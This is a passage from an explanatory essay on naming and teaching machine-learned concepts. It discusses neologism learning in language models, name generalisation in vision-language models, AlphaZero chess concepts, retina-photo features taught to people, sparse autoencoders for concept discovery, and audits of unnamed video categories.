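A stronger objection is that existing words are enough, because people can always write a longer description. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but point out that describing a house every time instead of saying "house" would be tedious. For video categories, I expect the need for a new word to depend on how often people refer to the category. "A circling movement that slows to a stop" is fine in a report that mentions cluster 57 twice, but an engineer who works with the cluster every day might want something shorter.

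### Teaching new words to models

A new word is more useful if the model learns it too. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this with text in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a new word to Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google, and trained only the list of numbers that the model uses to encode that word. Each training example was a question that ended with a request for a "[new word] answer", followed by an answer that showed the intended concept, such as flattery or brevity.

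They measured success as the share of a gap that the word closed:

share = (score with the word − ordinary score) ÷ (score of the training examples − ordinary score)

For example, ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. A word that brought the average down to 10 sentences would close 79% of the gap (32.9 of 41.7 sentences). Across seven concepts, the new words closed 92% on average.

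The team then asked the model what each new word meant and replaced the word in the request with the model's description. Long descriptions, which another model had summarised from answers to a questionnaire, closed 83% of the gap, while the first synonym the original model gave closed only 25%.

Some of these synonyms worked on the model but would puzzle a person. One synonym for the word that meant "single sentence" was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They are a good reason for caution with automatic descriptions of video categories, since a description written by one model can work well for another and still mean nothing to people.

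Most concepts in these experiments were human ones that the researchers had chosen. The closest to a machine concept was "answers that a stronger model would find more probable". The new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the model saw five examples instead. The word worked well for controlling the model, but people don't learn from it what makes those answers more probable.

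Models may also apply a new word more widely than people do. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) gave invented names to 90 objects in still images, then changed the objects step by step. Thirty people and five vision-language models rated how well the name still fitted, from 1 to 7. After ten rounds of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating was below 3, while most models were still between 4 and 6. One of the models, Qwen2-VL, also rated whether two completely different objects shared a name, and it gave a 6 to 30% of 1,000 such pairs. Newer models may do better, but anyone who coins a word for a video category should check that people and the model apply it to the same clips.

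### Does a word create false confidence?

A name can make a category seem better understood than it is. Eight of the ten people who named cluster 57 were sure of a wrong name. In the image studies, raters felt most confident about DINOv2's features even though they understood them poorly. A coined word could have the same effect once people get used to it.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the opposite, because an unfamiliar word reminds people that the concept is unfamiliar. The results from Tür and colleagues partly fit this. By the last round of changes, people rated completely new objects about two points lower than familiar ones, even though both had invented names. People seem to be cautious with a name for something they have only just encountered. This caution may well wear off with use, but the study didn't follow people long enough to test this.

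It would be easy to test with video whether a coined word helps people learn a category. Half the raters could learn the category from examples alone, and the other half from the same examples with a coined word. If the word raises raters' confidence but not their accuracy, it does more harm than good.

### Teaching machine concepts to people

The best-known attempt to teach people a machine's concepts used chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play better than any human. They looked for directions in its representations that explained why it chose one plan over another.

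AlphaZero considers many possible sequences of moves. The researchers compared the sequence it preferred with a worse one and looked for the simplest direction v that was stronger throughout the preferred sequence:

minimise Σ|vᵢ|, such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every move *t*

Here zₜ⁺ is the representation of the position after *t* moves of the preferred sequence, and zₜ⁻ is the same for the worse sequence. Suppose each representation has only two numbers. The preferred sequence gives (3, 1) and then (4, 2), and the worse one gives (1, 1) and then (2, 3). Only the first number is higher for the preferred sequence both times, so v = (1, 0) is a suitable direction. As printed, the condition would also allow v = (0, 0), so the calculation presumably requires a minimum difference.

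This produced many candidates. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI system learn to play similar positions, and only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. The first test could be useful for video too. If a second model can't learn a cluster from examples, it may not be worth asking people to try.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated a concept. After studying AlphaZero's solutions to such positions, they chose its moves more often in new ones. The concepts had no names, and the researchers say it's difficult to label them without oversimplifying. In one example, most players would continue an attack on the king, but AlphaZero moves its queen away to regroup on the other side of the board. The nearest label the researchers offer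 is "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would do little to help a player find the move.

This is good evidence that people can learn from examples something they can't easily put into words, but weaker evidence about how much they learned, because there were only four players and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions. World champions are also the people most likely to succeed, and a warehouse worker or a patient who wants to understand a video system doesn't have their training or time.

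A study of eye photographs is more encouraging about ordinary people. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained a network to tell male from female retinas, then used heatmaps and synthetic images to guess what it was responding to. They listed 14 possible differences. Nine held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those nine held up on another 400. For example, male eyes had more branches in their blood vessels and a darker area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

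They then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such photographs. The training took about 15 minutes and included 50 practice pairs with feedback. Before and after it, participants looked at 100 pairs and chose the male eye in each:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 66.2% |

The non-experts learned as much as the doctors. Everyone received both the explanations and the practice, so we can't tell which helped. The study also doesn't show that people learned to recognize the features the network uses, because the five differences between eyes are real but the network may or may not use them.

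People's scores can be compared directly with the AUC, a common measure for networks: the probability of ranking a random male eye as more male than a random female one. People scored 66%, close to the network in this study, which scored 0.66 on one set of photographs and 0.73 on another. The network trained on 84,743 photographs scored 0.93. The photographs differ, but people probably learned only a small part of what a good network can detect.

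When people cannot name a video category, researchers can write down several guesses about what it responds to, test each guess on new clips, and teach people only the guesses that pass. This takes more work than asking someone to name the category, but it gives researchers several chances to reject a wrong name.

### Sparse autoencoders for discovery

Researchers must find a category before they can teach it. *Position* argues that sparse autoencoders are best at discovering concepts that nobody specified beforehand, as opposed to acting on a concept that someone has already specified, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs.

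SAEs have done poorly at acting on known concepts. In one evaluation of 113 text classification tasks, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the original representation. This makes sense because an SAE loses some of the original information. Asking a language model to write about a chosen concept also worked better than turning up an SAE feature.

The results are better when the concept is unknown. Movva and colleagues wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on headlines, selected the features that predicted clicks and had a language model describe them. This gave more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and raters found them more helpful. *Position* points out that mistakes also matter less here. Once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers no longer need the feature, because they can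 label the headlines for that concept directly and check whether it predicts clicks.

An "unknown" concept in this argument is one the researcher couldn't have specified in advance, though it may be entirely familiar once someone sees it, as "surprise" in a headline would be. *Position* also defines concepts as things people can describe in natural language, so its successes provide little evidence about features that people can't readily describe. For those, raters would have to learn the category from examples before they could label new clips, and the check would be limited by how well they learned it.

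Most of the examples are text, but the argument probably applies to video as well, since nobody can list in advance everything a video model might respond to. A critic could reasonably reply that the most important problems involve known concepts. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether a model uses the patient's sex should test the model for that directly.

### Audits and appeals

When a decision depends on a category that nobody can name, the person affected can't easily argue that the category was a bad reason for it. An auditor can do more, because some checks don't require a name.

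One option is to compare error rates between groups. The developers of the retina network with 86.5% accuracy tested it on 252 photographs from an eye clinic. Its accuracy was 85.4% for healthy eyes but 69.4% for eyes with disease at the fovea, the part of the retina used for sharp vision. They found this weakness without knowing which differences between male and female eyes the network used. The weakness also indicates that the network probably depends on the fovea, though none of the five differences that Delavari and colleagues confirmed involves that area.

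Another check is to remove a category and see which decisions change, as Lee and colleagues did with TraCE's unnamed motion concepts. This requires access to the model's internals, which someone appealing a decision may not have.

SAEs could help an auditor decide where to look. Movva and colleagues examined data from people choosing between chatbot answers and found that people often preferred toxic answers and often rejected answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. An audit with a fixed list of suspected biases could easily have missed the second pattern. *Position* proposes similar searches for the features behind high-stakes decisions but does not test them.

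These methods find problems across many cases, whereas an appeal concerns only one. In the retina study, people still chose the wrong eye in about a third of the pairs after training, so a doctor who had learned all five differences couldn't reliably check the network's answer for a single patient. A person challenging a video system's decision could have the same difficulty, even with a good set of examples. They could argue that their clip doesn't resemble the examples, but that would be weak evidence of a mistake if the category depends on something people barely perceive.
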